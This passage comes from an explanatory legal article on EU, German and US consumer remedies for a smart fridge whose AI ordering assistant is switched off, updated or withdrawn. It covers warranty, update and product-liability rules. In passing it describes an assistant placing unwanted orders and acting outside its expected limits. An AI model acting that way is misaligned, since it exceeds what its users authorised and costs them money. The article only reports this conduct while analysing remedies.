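None of these remedies compensates the buyer for spoiled food or unwanted orders. The EU directives leave damages to national law. Under German law, a seller generally owes damages only if it was at fault, and a shop often isn't at fault for the maker's bad design. The European Law Institute considers the existing remedies inadequate for assistants, because a repair may prevent further bad orders but won't refund those already placed. It suggests a limited EU right to damages when an assistant acts outside its expected limits, similar to the right package travellers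 already have.

### When the maker disclosed the dependence

A maker can sell a fridge that cools only while its assistant is on, but the shop must tell the buyer specifically about this before the sale, and the buyer must accept it separately and actively. An online shop could ask the buyer to tick an empty box next to the words "This fridge stops cooling when the ordering assistant is off". A sentence in the manual or a general "I accept the terms" is not enough.

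If the buyer ticks the box, the household has little chance of a sales-law claim over the cooling. It still has a claim if the contract promised otherwise, for instance if the product description said the fridge "works fully without AI".

There are good arguments for allowing such sales. The software company might pay the maker a commission on groceries, which could cut the fridge's price by €150. A buyer who expects to use the assistant every day may sensibly prefer the cheaper fridge. Some features, such as planning around hourly electricity prices, unavoidably depend on the assistant, and a buyer can't complain when they stop along with it.

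The price argument doesn't justify stopping the compressor, though. A maker worried about losing €150 in commission could charge €150 more, or sell the ordering service at a discount to people who commit to it for a year. Either would recover the money without putting food at risk. Disclosure is also a weak protection if the buyer sees the box at the end of a long checkout, and it doesn't protect someone who later buys the fridge second-hand.

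### When an update created the dependence

Suppose the fridge cooled without its assistant for a year, and then an update moved the temperature control into the assistant's software. If the fridge is a good with digital elements, the shop is liable for the faulty update and must restore the fridge, even if the software company supplied it. Going back to the old version could count as a repair if it doesn't reopen a security hole.

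In its defence, the shop could argue that the assistant was not a digital element at the time of sale, because the fridge could cool without the assistant, and that the shop is liable only for faults that existed at delivery. The clarification the European Law Institute wants would defeat this argument.

Even without it, the household has a good reply. The European Union's definition of digital content includes operating systems and "any other software", so it should also cover the program that runs the compressor. The fridge can't cool without that program. If the update changed the program, the household can base its claim on that and avoid the dispute about the assistant.

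The household can refuse updates, but if the shop explained that an update was necessary, the shop may not be liable for faults that the update would have prevented. Since 27 September 2026, EU rules on unfair commercial practices have prohibited traders from hiding that an update will make a product with digital elements work less well. A maker that moves the temperature control into the assistant should therefore say so before people install the update.

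Some updates change the assistant in ways the household dislikes without breaking anything. The European Law Institute gives the example of a supplier switching an assistant to a different food store whose employment practices the consumer objects to. Directive 2019/770 would let the consumer end the contract for an assistant obtained separately, but the sales directive has no equivalent right for one built into a product. The institute calls this a gap but is unsure how to fill it, since making a seller take back a working coffee machine might be disproportionate.

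### When the supplier withdrew the assistant

The supplier may also shut the assistant down. If the fridge then stops cooling, the household has a claim similar to the one it would have after using the off switch, because the fridge depended on the assistant from the start. If only the ordering stops, the claim depends on what the sales contract promised and how long a buyer could reasonably expect the service to last.

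The European Law Institute discusses a coffee machine bought in 2023 whose assistant stops receiving updates, including security updates, a few years later. The machine still makes coffee, but the owner has to choose between a security risk and a new machine. The institute thinks the owner could challenge this as a failure of durability. Under the sales directive, buyers can normally expect updates for at least as long as the seller is liable for faults, but no fixed number of years applies. They can sometimes expect security updates for longer.

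The time limit is a bigger obstacle here than in the other cases, because suppliers tend to withdraw old services. If the supplier withdraws the assistant in the fridge's fifth year, a German household will usually be too late to claim against the shop.

Rules that apply from 31 July 2026 may help with older fridges. The EU's Right to Repair Directive requires makers of fridges and some other products to repair them on request, free or for a reasonable price, after the seller's liability has ended. For fridges, this covers faults in parts that EU design rules require makers to keep available, including thermostats, temperature sensors and circuit boards. Makers also must not use software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. It isn't clear whether a maker would have to rewrite working software that depends on a server that has been shut down, since no part has broken.

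The same directive extends the seller's liability by a year if the buyer chooses a repair. If the household buys a fridge on 1 December 2026 and has the shop repair it in 2027, the shop stays liable until December 2029.

Since 27 September 2026, shops have had to tell buyers how long the maker guarantees free software updates, but only if the maker provides that information. The Cyber Resilience Act will close most of this gap in December 2027, when makers must state the date security support ends.

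### Spoiled food and damaged property

Product liability law gives the household a claim against the maker, even if they have no contract with each other. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the software company may be liable too. Rules from 1985 still apply to fridges placed on the market earlier.

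The date matters for food because the 1985 rules cover property damage only above €500, while the new directive has no such threshold. A household that lost €150 of food could not claim under the 1985 rules.

| Loss | Contract claim against the shop | Claim against the maker under Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| The fridge itself | Repair, replacement, price reduction or refund | No |
| €150 of spoiled food | Only if national law allows damages | Yes, if the fridge was defective |
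| A wooden floor ruined by meltwater | Only if national law allows damages | Yes, if the fridge was defective |
| Food poisoning | Only if national law allows damages | Yes, if the fridge was defective |
| Forty litres of unwanted milk | Only if national law allows damages | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The household has to prove that the fridge was defective, that the household suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the maker refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when the technology makes the claim excessively difficult to prove.

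"Defective" has a narrower meaning here than in sales law. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a maker could argue that a warm fridge is useless but not dangerous. The household could reply that food that has warmed unnoticed can make people ill. It could also point out that, under the directive, a product's failure to prevent damage is a factor in deciding whether it is defective, if preventing damage is its purpose. A smoke alarm is a clear example, and a fridge is arguably another, since its purpose is to prevent food from spoiling. No court has yet decided this under the new directive.

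The buyer's consent before the sale protects the maker much less here. A contract can't exclude liability under the directive, and a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. But if the display showed 12 °C all day and the household ate the chicken anyway, a court could reduce their compensation.

Busch expects disputes about AI agents to involve product liability and cybersecurity rules as well as contract law, and leaves open whether the existing rules on defective digital content protect consumers well enough.

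### The United States

An American household would rely mainly on state warranty law. In most states, a shop that sells fridges implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, and the buyer has four years from delivery to sue. Many states let the shop disclaim this promise. Under federal law, a maker that gives a written warranty cannot disclaim implied warranties altogether, but it can often limit them to the length of the written one. Written warranties often exclude spoiled food.

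The Federal Trade Commission can act if a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Its staff closed the Revolv case without taking action, so it set no precedent. If a fridge stops cooling when its assistant is switched off, the maker might argue that the household could have avoided the harm by leaving the assistant on. That argument is weak if the household had no warning, or if leaving the assistant on meant paying for more unwanted orders.

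American buyers often can't find out how long a product's maker will provide software updates. In 2024, FTC staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found no such information for nearly 89% of them. The staff warned that some makers might be breaking federal warranty law, which requires them to make warranty terms available before a sale.

Consumer Reports found much the same for large appliances in 2024. Of the 21 brands it examined, two made no smart appliances and only three stated a support period. GE promised updates for two years from purchase or five years from the model's launch, whichever was longer, but customers had to download its app and open the licence agreement to learn this. Four brands owned by Whirlpool promised updates without saying for how long.

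In an August 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 2,154 American adults expected large appliances to last 12 years on average. An appliance bought when GE launches the model would have seven years of that expected life left when the guaranteed updates end. Consumer Reports has asked the FTC for guidelines that would make companies set minimum support periods.

Recent bills also focus on disclosure. A Massachusetts proposal, An Act Relative to Consumer Connected Devices, would require makers to state how long they will provide updates and to warn owners before support ends. In Congress, the Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act, reintroduced in 2025, would require makers to disclose cameras and microphones that buyers might not expect. Neither bill would help a household whose fridge is still supported but stops cooling when someone turns off the assistant.
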